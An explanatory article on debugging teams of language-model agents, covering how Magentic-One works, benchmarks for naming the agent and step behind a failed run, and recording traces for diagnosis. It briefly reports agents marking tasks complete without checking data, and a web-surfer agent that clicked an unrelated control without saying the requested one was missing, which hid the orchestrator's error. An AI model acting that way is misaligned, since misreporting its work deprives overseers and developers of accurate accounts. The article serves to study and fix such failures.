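# Debugging teams of language-model agents: inspecting their messages and finding which agent caused a failure

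## How a team of language-model agents works and how it fails

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn a model into an *agent* by giving it a role, written instructions, a memory of what has happened so far and, often, tools such as a web browser. An *agent team*, which research papers usually call a multi-agent system, is several agents working on one task by exchanging messages. These teams search the web, analyse files and write software, and they sometimes return wrong answers. Debugging a team means finding out which agent made a mistake, at what point, and what change would fix it.

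### Magentic-One, the model team

Much of the research on this problem uses Magentic-One, an open-source team of five agents from Microsoft Research (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-One*, 2024). The *orchestrator* plans the work and instructs the others. The web surfer operates a browser, the file surfer opens documents, and the coder writes Python programs. The executor (ComputerTerminal in the original paper) contains no language model. It runs the coder's programs and returns their output.

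When a task arrives, the orchestrator first fills in a "task ledger" with the facts it has, the facts it must look up or work out, and educated guesses. It then writes a plan in plain English that assigns steps to agents. The plan is a hint that agents don't have to follow exactly. The orchestrator then enters a loop and answers five questions on each pass: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. A counter goes up whenever the orchestrator detects repetition or a lack of progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator reflects on what may have gone wrong, revises the plan, clears every agent's context, and restarts the loop.

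The web surfer turns each instruction into a single browser action, such as a click, and replies with a screenshot and a written description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, since the orchestrator cannot act on the page directly and relies on the web surfer to do so and report back.

The work stops when the orchestrator judges the task complete or the team hits a limit on time or attempts. In both cases, the orchestrator reviews the transcript and reports a final answer, or its best guess if it has no final answer. A team that got stuck may therefore finish the same way as one that succeeded.

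### Messages, steps and traces

A *message* is text or data that one agent sends to one or more others. Magentic-One runs on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agent teams. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) explains how messages travel in AutoGen. Every message goes to a central runtime, which queues it and then passes it to the intended recipients. A receiving agent may then query its language model, use a tool, change its state (the web surfer may move to a new page, for example) and send a new message, which joins the queue. Agents can also write "thoughts" to the log, which no other agent receives.

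Most research on finding the culprit assumes a *turn-based protocol*, in which exactly one agent acts at a time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write such a team as

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{N}, S, A, P, \phi \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of possible states and $A$ the set of possible actions. The function $\phi(t)$ gives the agent that acts at time $t$. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state, the action and the agent that took it.

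One turn, in which one agent acts and the system records the result, is a *step*. A *run* is one execution of the team on one task, from the request to the final answer or stop. The ordered record of a run is its *trace*, which papers also call a log or trajectory:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action the active agent takes at that time, and $T$ is the time when the run ends. Because $\phi(t)$ gives a single agent for each step, identifying the faulty step also identifies the agent.

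Asynchronous teams do not fit this description. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines one example, HyperAgent, a software-engineering team whose worker agents take subtasks from queues and process them in parallel. Two agents may work at the same moment, so one log entry may not have influenced the next. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic debugging, excludes asynchronous logs. Such settings are not unusual; Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, for example, ranks agents on a benchmark that runs asynchronously and requires them to collaborate with other agents. Accuracy figures from turn-based teams need fresh tests before they can be applied to asynchronous ones.

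### Where the test tasks come from

Most of the failed runs in this research come from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, each with one short answer that a program can check. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 web tasks that take a person at least several minutes, such as finding nearby gyms with early classes.

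In late 2024 Magentic-One completed 38% of GAIA's test questions and scored 27.7% on AssistantBench, which gave researchers many failures to study. Systems have since improved a great deal, and the top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard, dated 3 June 2026, scores 93.36%. Zhang and colleagues collected failed runs from teams that nearly all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current teams may well fail in a different mix of ways.

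### Failure without a crash

Ma and colleagues study failures in which a run proceeds without interruption but ends in a wrong or unsatisfactory result. They exclude ordinary software errors such as crashes.

Magentic-One gave wrong answers to two GAIA questions that Epperson and colleagues tested it on. One asks how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The correct answer is 519, but the team gave a different number after exchanging 71 messages. The other asks which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu, but the team gave a different answer after 90 messages. In each case, the developer starts with a wrong answer and a log of 6,000 to 7,000 words.

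A conventional program often stops at the line where something breaks, and the error message gives the line number. Agents communicate in natural language, so software that checks only the format of their messages will accept false statements and vague instructions. The agents themselves often fail to check the content. When Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the problems in Magentic-One's logs, the second most common type was insufficient verification, where agents marked a task as complete without properly checking the data behind it.

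An unchecked error then spreads because one agent's output becomes another's input, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human oversight of autonomous systems, points out. In the question about presidents' birthplaces, for example, the web surfer might leave Honolulu off its list. The coder would then write a correct program to compare longitudes, the executor would run it without an error, and the orchestrator, given a completed calculation, would report the two cities it names. Each later agent would handle its input correctly, but the answer would still be wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives this delay between cause and effect as one reason agents are harder to debug than classical systems. A long run may also contain several mistakes, some of them harmless. Researchers therefore look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake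 whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

A developer can reproduce a fault in an ordinary program by running the same input again, but this often doesn't work with a team of agents. Language models choose their words partly at random, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) identifies live web results and long chains of reasoning steps as two more sources of variation in GAIA tasks. Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* page rates 15 agents on how consistently they reach the same outcome when they repeat a task. Their scores range from 0.58 to 0.84, where 1 would mean the same outcome every time. An agent can score high by failing consistently. One of the agents at 0.84 answers only 12.9% of the questions correctly.

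This variation makes a second run hard to interpret. If the team fails once and then succeeds, the first failure may have come from a real defect, an unlucky choice of words or a web page that was temporarily down. Similarly, a team that succeeds after a repair might have succeeded without it.

Agents also keep state in their own memory and on the computer they work on. Fourney and colleagues describe a task that needs a missing Python library. The first team to attempt the task writes code that fails, then works out why and installs the library. Any team that runs later on the same machine already has the library, so it appears more capable than it is. To prevent this, the researchers built AutoGenBench, a testing tool that starts every task in a fresh, isolated software environment. It cannot reset the public web, which may change between runs.

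### The main kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues produced the most widely used classification of how teams of language-model agents fail, with 14 failure modes in three categories. They developed it by analyzing 150 traces in detail, and human annotators who applied it agreed closely, with a kappa score of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). They then used a language model to apply it to 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

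| Category | Share of failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Agents depart from the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history or lack a clear condition for stopping |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Agents restart the conversation, drift off the task or ignore what another agent has told them |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Agents check intermediate or final results badly, or not at all |

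The shares depend on the labelling model and on the particular frameworks and tasks, so they are only a rough guide to what is common. The categories still help a developer decide where to look. For a design issue, a developer can check the instructions each agent received before the run; for misalignment, the handoffs between agents; and for verification, the test the team applied before it stopped. The categories are not sharply separated in practice. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies the same classification to teams that adapt their own structure, notes that some problems span several stages of a run and spread through later interactions.

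Inter-agent misalignment is the category of failure specific to teams. Ma and colleagues describe a Magentic-One run in which the team was looking for information about 2015. The orchestrator told the web surfer to click on a control that did not exist on the page. Instead of reporting this, the web surfer clicked on a control unrelated to 2015, which hid the orchestrator's mistake. A developer who examined only one of the two agents would find only half of the fault.

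The classification also assumes that agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, as they did in the teams Cemri and colleagues studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep private state and act for different people or organisations. Three of the 14 modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) do not arise there, because each agent holds its own context. Other failures appear that are not in the original list. The table is therefore likely to fit less well when agents belong to different companies.

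### The debugging loop

To debug a failed run, developers repeatedly locate a suspicious point in the trace, form a hypothesis about what went wrong there, change something, and run the team again. Epperson and colleagues, who built the tool AGDebugger for doing this by hand, stress that these steps inform one another, since developers often learn more about the error by attempting a fix than by reading further.

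In the case of the missing control, the developer might suspect the orchestrator's instruction and rewrite that one message, perhaps telling the web surfer to list the controls on the page before it clicks anything. The team then continues from that point, with everything earlier unchanged. If the run now succeeds, the hypothesis gains support. Ma and colleagues count a hypothesis as refuted only if the run still fails after the agents have faithfully carried out the change, so the test is inconclusive if the web surfer ignored the new instruction.

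In 2024, a Magentic-One run could take tens of minutes and cost several US dollars. The developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed had to restart the whole workflow to test a change, even when the error came near the end. The same error did not always recur, so they needed several runs before they could trust a fix.

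## Deciding what counts as the agent and step responsible

*Failure attribution* means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. To measure how well a method does this, researchers must first decide what the right answer is, but they disagree about what "responsible" means. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that studies use the term for identifying an agent and a step, a type of error, a faulty interaction between agents, or a flaw in the workflow. Even studies that look for an agent and a step can name different agents in the same run.

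### The earliest decisive error

Many later studies build on the definition that Zhang and colleagues proposed. They write a mistake as a pair $(i,t)$, meaning that agent $i$ acts at step $t$ and its action $a_t$ is wrong. $Z(\tau)$ is 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test whether the mistake caused the failure, replace $a_t$ with a correct action, keep every earlier step as it was, and let the run continue. This gives a modified run, $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the modified run succeeds:

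$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

The product is 1 if the mistake is decisive and 0 if it is not. A run may contain several decisive errors. The definition puts them in a set $C(\tau)$ and selects the earliest:

$$C(\tau)=\{(i,t) \mid \Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1\}, \qquad (i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t$$

In this example, a simplified team answers the earlier question about presidents' birthplaces. The team now includes a verifier, an agent instructed to check every list before the others use it. The team takes five steps and gets the answer wrong.

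| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this action alone rescue the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for a list of birthplaces, and wrongly guesses in its plan that Lincoln was born in Illinois | No, the list would still lack Honolulu |
| 2 | Web surfer | Returns a list without Honolulu | Yes |
| 3 | Verifier | Approves the list as complete | Yes, the web surfer would get the list back and add Honolulu |
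| 4 | Coder | Correctly computes the farthest pair on the list, Braintree and Yorba Linda | There is no mistake to correct |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Reports the coder's result | There is no mistake to correct |

The guess about Lincoln is a mistake, but correcting it would not change the answer. $C(\tau)$ therefore contains (web surfer, 2) and (verifier, 3). Step 2 comes first, so the web surfer is the responsible agent.

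Whether correcting a mistake leads to success depends on how the other agents behave afterward. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost any mistake decisive. If every agent after step 1 acted correctly, correcting the guess about Lincoln would also lead to success, because the web surfer would return a complete list. The definition separates harmless mistakes from harmful ones only if the other agents behave as they normally would. Ma and colleagues apply it this way when they edit a message and let the team resume.

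The formula also identifies no responsible agent when a run contains two independent mistakes. Suppose the web surfer leaves out Honolulu and the coder compares latitudes instead of longitudes. Correcting either mistake alone still gives a wrong answer, so $C(\tau)$ is empty. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing harmful outcomes in multi-agent systems, handles such cases with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. An agent's degree is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent's message. The web surfer and the coder would each get 1/2. In the five-step run above, the web surfer and the verifier would each get 1, since correcting either is enough. The degrees need not add up to one, because they are not shares of the blame.

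A yes-or-no test also works poorly for agents that act partly at random, because a corrected run may succeed once and fail the next time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead draws a new action for a step from the same model, runs the system forward, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. When steps interact, it divides the credit using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every possible order of the steps. The procedure is better at detecting unlucky choices than systematic faults. If the web surfer leaves out Honolulu nearly every time, redrawing its action will barely change the outcome, even though a correct list would change it.

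### Blaming the agent that should have caught the mistake

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assign responsibility to the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. The labels in their benchmark, TraceElephant, mark this step in 220 failed traces. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, they consider the run recoverable until that agent misses it. In their example, an agent invents a fact at step $t$ and a verifier that should detect the error at step $t+2$ does not, so they hold the verifier responsible.

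This rule assigns responsibility for the failure in the five-step run to the verifier at step 3. When the web surfer returned the incomplete list, the verifier had yet to check it. After the verifier approved the list, no remaining agent was assigned to question it. The earliest-error rule would instead label the same trace "web surfer, step 2".

Each label suggests a different repair. A developer who blames the web surfer might tell it to compare its list with a second source. One who blames the verifier might tell it to count the entries, which would also catch omissions by other agents. Both repairs could work, so the trace alone isn't enough to decide which label is right.

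Chen and colleagues also give a formula. With $\mathcal{F}(\tau_{\le t})$ for the set of all feasible ways the run could continue after step $t$, and $\oplus$ for joining the two parts, it reads:

$$t^*=\min\{t : Z(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau')=1 \ \text{ for every } \tau'\in\mathcal{F}(\tau_{\le t})\}$$

The formula is stricter than the verbal rule. Language models can produce almost any text, so there is nearly always a feasible continuation in which some agent notices the error. For example, the coder might happen to remember that Obama was born in Honolulu. Taken literally, the formula would therefore move most labels towards the end of the run. Yet Chen and colleagues report that the labelled steps for Magentic-One cluster early, which suggests that their annotators followed the principle about roles rather than the formula.

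That principle works only when roles are clear. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator checks on every pass whether the team is making progress, so it arguably shares responsibility for every mistake a sub-agent makes. Annotators have to decide how much checking the orchestrator's role includes, and they may reasonably disagree.

*SearchAuditor* (2026), which diagnoses failures in agents that carry out long searches, takes the opposite position. Under its rules, a mistake can be decisive even if the run could still have recovered, because almost every failed run could in principle have been rescued later. The decisive step is where the agent set out on the wrong path, so the web surfer is again responsible.

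### How experts labelled Who&When

Zhang and colleagues applied their definition in Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 teams. Each run has labels for the responsible agent and step, along with a written explanation. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench. Magentic-One produced 58 of the runs, and the other 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled, one for each task. The CaptainAgent runs have at most 10 steps, while the longest Magentic-One run has 130.

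Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs in three rounds:

1. They divided the runs equally, and each expert labelled a third of them. Each also marked which labels they were unsure about, which came to between 15% and 30% depending on the expert.
2. They discussed the uncertain labels together. A majority was not enough; they kept talking until everyone was persuaded.
3. Each expert checked labels by another. Where they found a problem, they discussed it and relabelled the run if necessary.

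The three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per run. It was difficult partly because a trace doesn't always contain the evidence. When a web-surfing agent failed to find a fact, the annotators had to visit the websites themselves to check whether the fact was there.

The written guidelines differ from the formula. They tell annotators to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, with some room for subjectivity, and then to find that agent's first mistake. They don't require that correcting this mistake would have made the run succeed. In the example above, an annotator who blamed the orchestrator for not checking the list would have to label step 1, where it made the harmless guess about Lincoln. If no agent made an obvious mistake, the annotator still has to pick an agent.

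The Who&When annotators did not rerun any of the teams, so each label is an expert's judgement about what a correction would have done. Scoring a method against these labels measures how often it agrees with that judgement.

TraceElephant's annotators followed a similar three-round procedure, and Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This suggests that people who can see the whole trace, including each agent's inputs, agree fairly well about which agent was responsible and somewhat less well about which step. It isn't clear how many traces these figures are based on, because the annotators divided the traces among themselves in the first round.

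### A second look at 29 labels

Ma and colleagues reviewed Who&When's labels for 29 Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions. They left out a thirtieth run because its question was ambiguous. They judged 14 of the 29 labels uncertain for one or more of three reasons.

In nine runs, the team made several attempts, and each new plan can bring its own mistakes. In the run with the non-existent control, the team was looking for an entry in a NASA picture archive from the first week of August 2015. It first scrolled through the archive, then tried a calendar, then went back to scrolling, and finally tried to work out the page's address. The run ended when a content filter blocked a request to the language model. The official label is step 32, in the first attempt, where the web surfer did not scroll straight to the bottom as instructed. The instruction to click the non-existent control came in the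 second attempt, between steps 53 and 55. A method that named that instruction would score zero, even though the instruction was a real fault.

Choosing the earliest decisive error settles such cases in principle, but it favours errors in the first attempt, even if the team later abandoned that approach and had a fair chance of succeeding with another. Ma and colleagues instead split a run wherever the team replans and look for a separate error in each attempt.

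Five labels were uncertain because more than one agent was at fault and a label can name only one. The missing control is also an example, since both the orchestrator and the web surfer were at fault. In another run, the orchestrator told the file surfer to process a PDF when it was unclear whether the web surfer had downloaded it, and the file surfer could not find it. The orchestrator should have checked that the file existed, and the web surfer should have reported whether it had saved it.

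In seven runs, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. This is their most serious objection because it means the label may be wrong, not just one of several correct labels.

Their notes also record a problem that they did not count as uncertainty. In five runs whose labels they accepted, a content filter blocked a request to the language model at the labelled step. This error may well have ended the run, but it is hard to call it an agent's mistake. A developer who rewrote that agent's instructions might not address the cause of the failure.

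Models scored lower on runs with uncertain labels. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the step responsible, it matched the label in 53% of the 15 runs with certain labels and 7% of the 14 with uncertain ones. GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. This is good evidence that a low score on Who&When partly reflects the labels, but it doesn't show how much. The uncertain runs often contain several attempts, which would make them harder to diagnose even with perfect labels. The reviewers also came to suspect the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, so they may have been more willing to doubt labels that the models hadn't matched. The sample is also small, so GPT-5's 7% represents only about one match.

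### Accepting several answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement about the responsible step is often legitimate, because whether an action looks like a mistake depends on what the reader thinks the team should have done. In one of the paper's examples, the team starts by writing code. An analyst who expects the team to search the web first sees this as an error, while another considers it acceptable and places the failure at a different step.

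Their benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps such differences. Of its 289 runs, 169 come from Magentic-One and 120 from teams that CaptainAgent assembled, for a total of 121 team configurations. The researchers hired three experts through the freelancing site Upwork, after an interview and a trial task. Each expert independently marked every step of every run as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect step, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. The annotation took about 346 hours in total, roughly four times as long as it took for Who&When.

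MP-Bench ranks the steps in each run by the share of the three experts who marked them, so the experts did not have to reach a consensus. In the five-step example, if all three experts marked the web surfer's list (step 2), two marked the verifier's approval (step 3), and one marked the guess about Lincoln (step 1), the steps would be ranked in that order.

Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

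In and colleagues call the marked steps "failure-inducing", but their guidelines ask annotators to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same mistake. Two experts could therefore agree completely about what ruined a run and still differ over a dozen minor slips, so these figures don't mean that experts disagree about the decisive error 60% of the time. Nor does agreement on a step make it decisive, which is just as important for debugging. All three experts might mark the guess about Lincoln because it is plainly false, and it would then share the top of the ranking even though correcting it would not help.

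To score a model, In and colleagues ask it three times for all the mistakes in a run. They rank the steps by how often the model named them, and compare this ranking with the experts' using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure that is common in research on search engines. In its usual form it is:

$$\text{nDCG@5}=\frac{\text{DCG@5}}{\text{best possible DCG@5}}, \qquad \text{DCG@5}=\sum_{r=1}^{5}\frac{2^{g_r}-1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

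Here $g_r$ is the weight of the step the model ranked $r$-th, and it grows with the number of experts who marked that step. A model gets the most credit for ranking the steps marked by the most experts at the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, where random guessing scored 0.13. On the shorter CaptainAgent runs it scored 0.79, against 0.31 for guessing.

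In and colleagues conclude that models are better at this task than Who&When suggested, and that the earlier results were near chance because the benchmark allowed only one answer. The scores show that models find many of the steps that experts object to, but the reason for the improvement is unclear because MP-Bench differs from Who&When in its runs, its instructions to the model, its number of samples and its measure. A cleaner test would score one set of answers against both kinds of label. An nDCG of 0.44 is also harder to interpret in practical terms than a step-level accuracy of 44%, which means that the method named the labelled step in 44 runs out of 100.

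### One label or several

A single label makes accuracy easy to compute, and research groups that use the same labels can compare their methods directly. It also gives the developer one place to start. A method that returned eight suspicious steps for every run would rarely miss the important one, but the developer would still have to do most of the work of finding it. Zhang and colleagues' rule of taking the earliest decisive error is useful for the same reason, because without it, naming any of several mistakes could count as correct.

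A benchmark with single labels marks some correct diagnoses as wrong. This matters most for long runs with several attempts, where the labels are least certain. It also matters when researchers train a model on the labels, because the model learns whatever convention the annotators used. On short runs with one clear mistake, the two approaches will usually agree, and the single label is simpler.

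On current evidence, the best compromise for comparing methods is to use a single label, restrict the comparison to runs where independent annotators agree, and report the disputed runs separately. Several candidate labels are more useful for repairing a team, provided that each comes with a reason and a proposed correction. Neither kind of label shows whether the correction would work.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a model's diagnosis of a failed run without using human labels. They ask the model to pick a step and propose one replacement action. They then restore the run to the moment before that step, carry out the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. As a control, they do the same with the agent's original action, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The score is the difference between the two success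 rates. The model earns credit for any step that allows an effective repair, even if a human annotator would have chosen a different one.

A high score does not show that a model found the original cause of the failure because, as Canale and Soulis point out, an effective repair may come later than the cause. In the five-step example, a model that corrected the verifier would score as well as one that corrected the web surfer. Their tests also use a single agent in a simulated office where the same action always has the same effect, so they can restore any earlier state exactly. This is not guaranteed for teams that browse the live web.

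## Recording a run so that it can be diagnosed

A developer can find the faulty step only if the trace contains the evidence. The traces in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it was responding to, which makes some failures impossible to diagnose and many others harder.

### What a trace should contain

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant around fuller records. Each trace begins with metadata about the whole run: the task, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. Numbered steps follow, each with the agent's name, everything the agent received, its response, and a log of any tool it used. The log gives the tool's name, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded.

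The format has no field for a message's recipient, so a developer has to infer the recipient from the inputs of later agents. The field is worth adding when agents don't all read the same conversation.

Suppose the team that answered the question about presidents' birthplaces had kept this record of the verifier's step. It loosely follows TraceElephant's format, with a recipient added:

```json
{
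  "step_id": 3,
  "agent_name": "Verifier",
  "recipient": "Coder",
  "input_context": {
    "instructions": "Check that each city is in the state given.",
    "list": "Braintree, Massachusetts; ... Yorba Linda, California"
  },
  "output_content": "I have checked the list and it is correct.",
  "tool_logs": []
}
```

The verifier's input shows that its instructions covered only whether the cities matched their states. It did what the developer had asked, so the instructions need to change. A developer who saw only the output might think the verifier had carelessly missed the absence of Honolulu, and tell it to be more thorough or give it a stronger model. The verifier would have been at fault if its instructions had also asked for missing entries, but its output could have been identical. The empty tool log shows that the verifier looked nothing up and relied on what its model remembered.

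Some output logs, such as those in Who&When, include an agent's reasoning or a description of its tool calls. Chen and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a developer still can't tell which messages and instructions the agent received. They estimate that developers cannot reliably identify the cause of failure from outputs alone in at least 21% of Who&When's 184 runs. For one such run, they restored the missing inputs by rerunning the original system, which removed most of the ambiguity.

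### Capturing a trace with a proxy

Chen and colleagues record runs with a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the language model, instead of adding logging code to every agent, which takes time and makes it easy to miss something. They configure the agents to send their model requests to the proxy, without changing the agents' code or prompts. For each request, the proxy saves the messages and settings, forwards them to the model, saves the response and returns it to the agent.

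The proxy therefore keeps an exact copy of what the model received, including any text the framework inserted. Its record of tool use is less complete, because it can record only the calls that appear in a model's responses and the results that appear in later requests. It does not directly record work done elsewhere, such as when Magentic-One's executor runs programs without calling a model.

A request also doesn't always identify the agent that sent it. Chen and colleagues recover the names by searching for text patterns, such as "Planner:" at the start of a message, and then number the steps in chronological order. This takes little compute and works across frameworks, but the search could identify the wrong agent when a message quotes another one.

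Even the number of steps in a run depends on how it is recorded. Chen and colleagues found that Magentic-One made an average of 28.8 model calls per run in Who&When and 29.3 in TraceElephant. But Who&When lists many more steps because it splits the orchestrator's choice of the next agent into several entries. Picking one step out of 80 is harder than picking one out of 30, so step-level accuracies from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

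### How much the missing inputs matter

Chen and colleagues collected 380 traces from three systems and kept the 220 that ended in failure. CaptainAgent produced 85 of these and Magentic-One 91, all on tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench. The other 44, a fifth of the dataset, come from SWE-agent, which repairs faults in real software projects. SWE-agent is a single agent, not a team, but the researchers treat its planning and tool-use modules as separate components.

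The labels mark the step where failure became inevitable, but at least one is missing. *ReCast* (2026), a later study of failure attribution, dropped a Magentic-One run because it had no root-cause label.

The researchers then tested five ways for a language model to find the responsible agent and step, using GPT-4o for the main results. The scores below are averages over the three systems. Scores in brackets are for a model that did not have the correct answer to the task.

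| Technique | What the model does | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Reads the whole trace in one request | 62.2% (58.0%) | 28.1% (22.7%) |
| Binary search | Repeatedly chooses the half that contains the error | 38.9% (37.4%) | 12.9% (9.1%) |
| Step-by-step | Reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the cause | 60.9% (54.0%) | 16.7% (12.5%) |
| Static agentic | Surveys the outputs, then opens the full record of any step it chooses | 65.9% (59.1%) | 30.3% (26.1%) |
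| Dynamic agentic | Does the same, then tests up to three suspects by running the system again | 66.7% (60.6%) | 33.3% (27.6%) |

To measure the value of a fuller trace, Chen and colleagues removed parts of it and repeated the test. These are the results for the static agentic technique:

| What the model could read | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
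| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The inputs matter more than the metadata, especially for finding the step. Removing both lowers accuracy by less than the sum of the separate drops, presumably because the two overlap (an agent's prompt, for example, can appear in both). The all-at-once technique shows the same pattern, with step-level accuracy falling from 0.28 to 0.16 and agent-level accuracy from 0.62 to 0.51. These reduced scores are close to GPT-4o's scores on Who&When, which supports the comparison between the two kinds of log.

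In their abstract for ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy by "up to 76.5%". This is a relative gain. Accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points, which is about 29 more correct answers in 220 runs. That is a large improvement for a change that requires no better model, but even with the full trace, the judge names the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) uses a similar design to study which evidence a diagnosis needs, keeping the run and its label fixed while varying what the model can read.

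Some errors remain hard to find because their effects appear much later. Chen and colleagues divided the labelled steps in Magentic-One's runs into three equal groups by time. Step-level accuracy was 8% for the earliest group, 19% for the middle group and 52% for the latest. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search based on it fails, while a late mistake often contradicts evidence already in the trace. Accuracy varied much less with time in the other two systems.

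Full inputs also make a trace much longer, because each one may repeat the conversation so far. Suppose a run has 30 steps, each adding 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and every agent reads all the earlier messages. The outputs come to 9,000 tokens and the inputs to about 130,000. The extra length may be why step-by-step reading did worse than all-at-once reading at finding the step, the reverse of the result on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that the accumulated text was more than the model could use effectively. The static agentic technique reads less of this text because it opens inputs only where they seem relevant.

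Each TraceElephant trace also comes with the software needed to run the system again. The dynamic agentic technique uses this to replay a run up to a suspected step, change the request at that point, and check whether the next three steps improve. Because it stops there, it tests whether the immediate problem goes away, not whether the run would succeed. Step-level accuracy rises from 30.3% to 33.3%, which Chen and colleagues report as a relative gain of 10%. Judging by the percentages for each system, that is about two more correct answers per system, or six out of 220 in total. This is weak evidence that replay helps, though longer or more systematic replays might help more.

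### Shared trace formats in late 2026

A proxy built for one project produces records that other tools may not be able to read. Huo and colleagues note that raw agent logs lack the standard structure that programs need to analyse failures. The main attempt at a standard comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of *spans*, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

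OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specify names for the fields in these records. They cover the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model and its settings, the number of tokens, and any error. The fields for input messages, output messages, system instructions and tool definitions are "opt-in", so a developer has to turn them on.

The default is sensible for privacy but poor for diagnosis. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that prompts contain users' personal data, may exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and often end up where access controls are looser than those on the developer's own database. But a default record of the birthplaces run would show only which agents ran and whether any operation returned an error, not the web surfer's list or the verifier's approval. That is less than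 Who&When provides, and of little use when a run ends in a wrong answer without crashing.

Developers can record the full content during testing, when the tasks don't have to involve real users. Chen and colleagues used only public benchmark tasks and ran the browser without personal profiles or cookies. They then removed file paths and possible personal identifiers before checking each trace by hand.

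A record may be incomplete even with content recording turned on, because the conventions allow recording software to filter or shorten input messages. If a list in the log breaks off halfway, the agent may have received only half of it, or it may have received the whole list and the recorder kept half. A recorder should therefore mark anything it cuts.

Busy systems may also keep only some of their traces. Holloran describes samplers that use information available when a span starts, such as the operation type and model provider, to decide what to keep. Nobody knows at that point whether the run will fail, so such a sampler can discard the traces of failures that a developer most needs.

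Holloran reports that, as of 4 December 2026, the conventions had their own repository and everything in it was still marked "Development", so field names can change. Companies are adopting the format anyway. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform in October, as a public beta. Connecting a new agent framework still takes considerable work. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers find suitable places in the framework to attach the recorder, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the output, and maintain the code as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and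 the code.

### What a full trace can still miss

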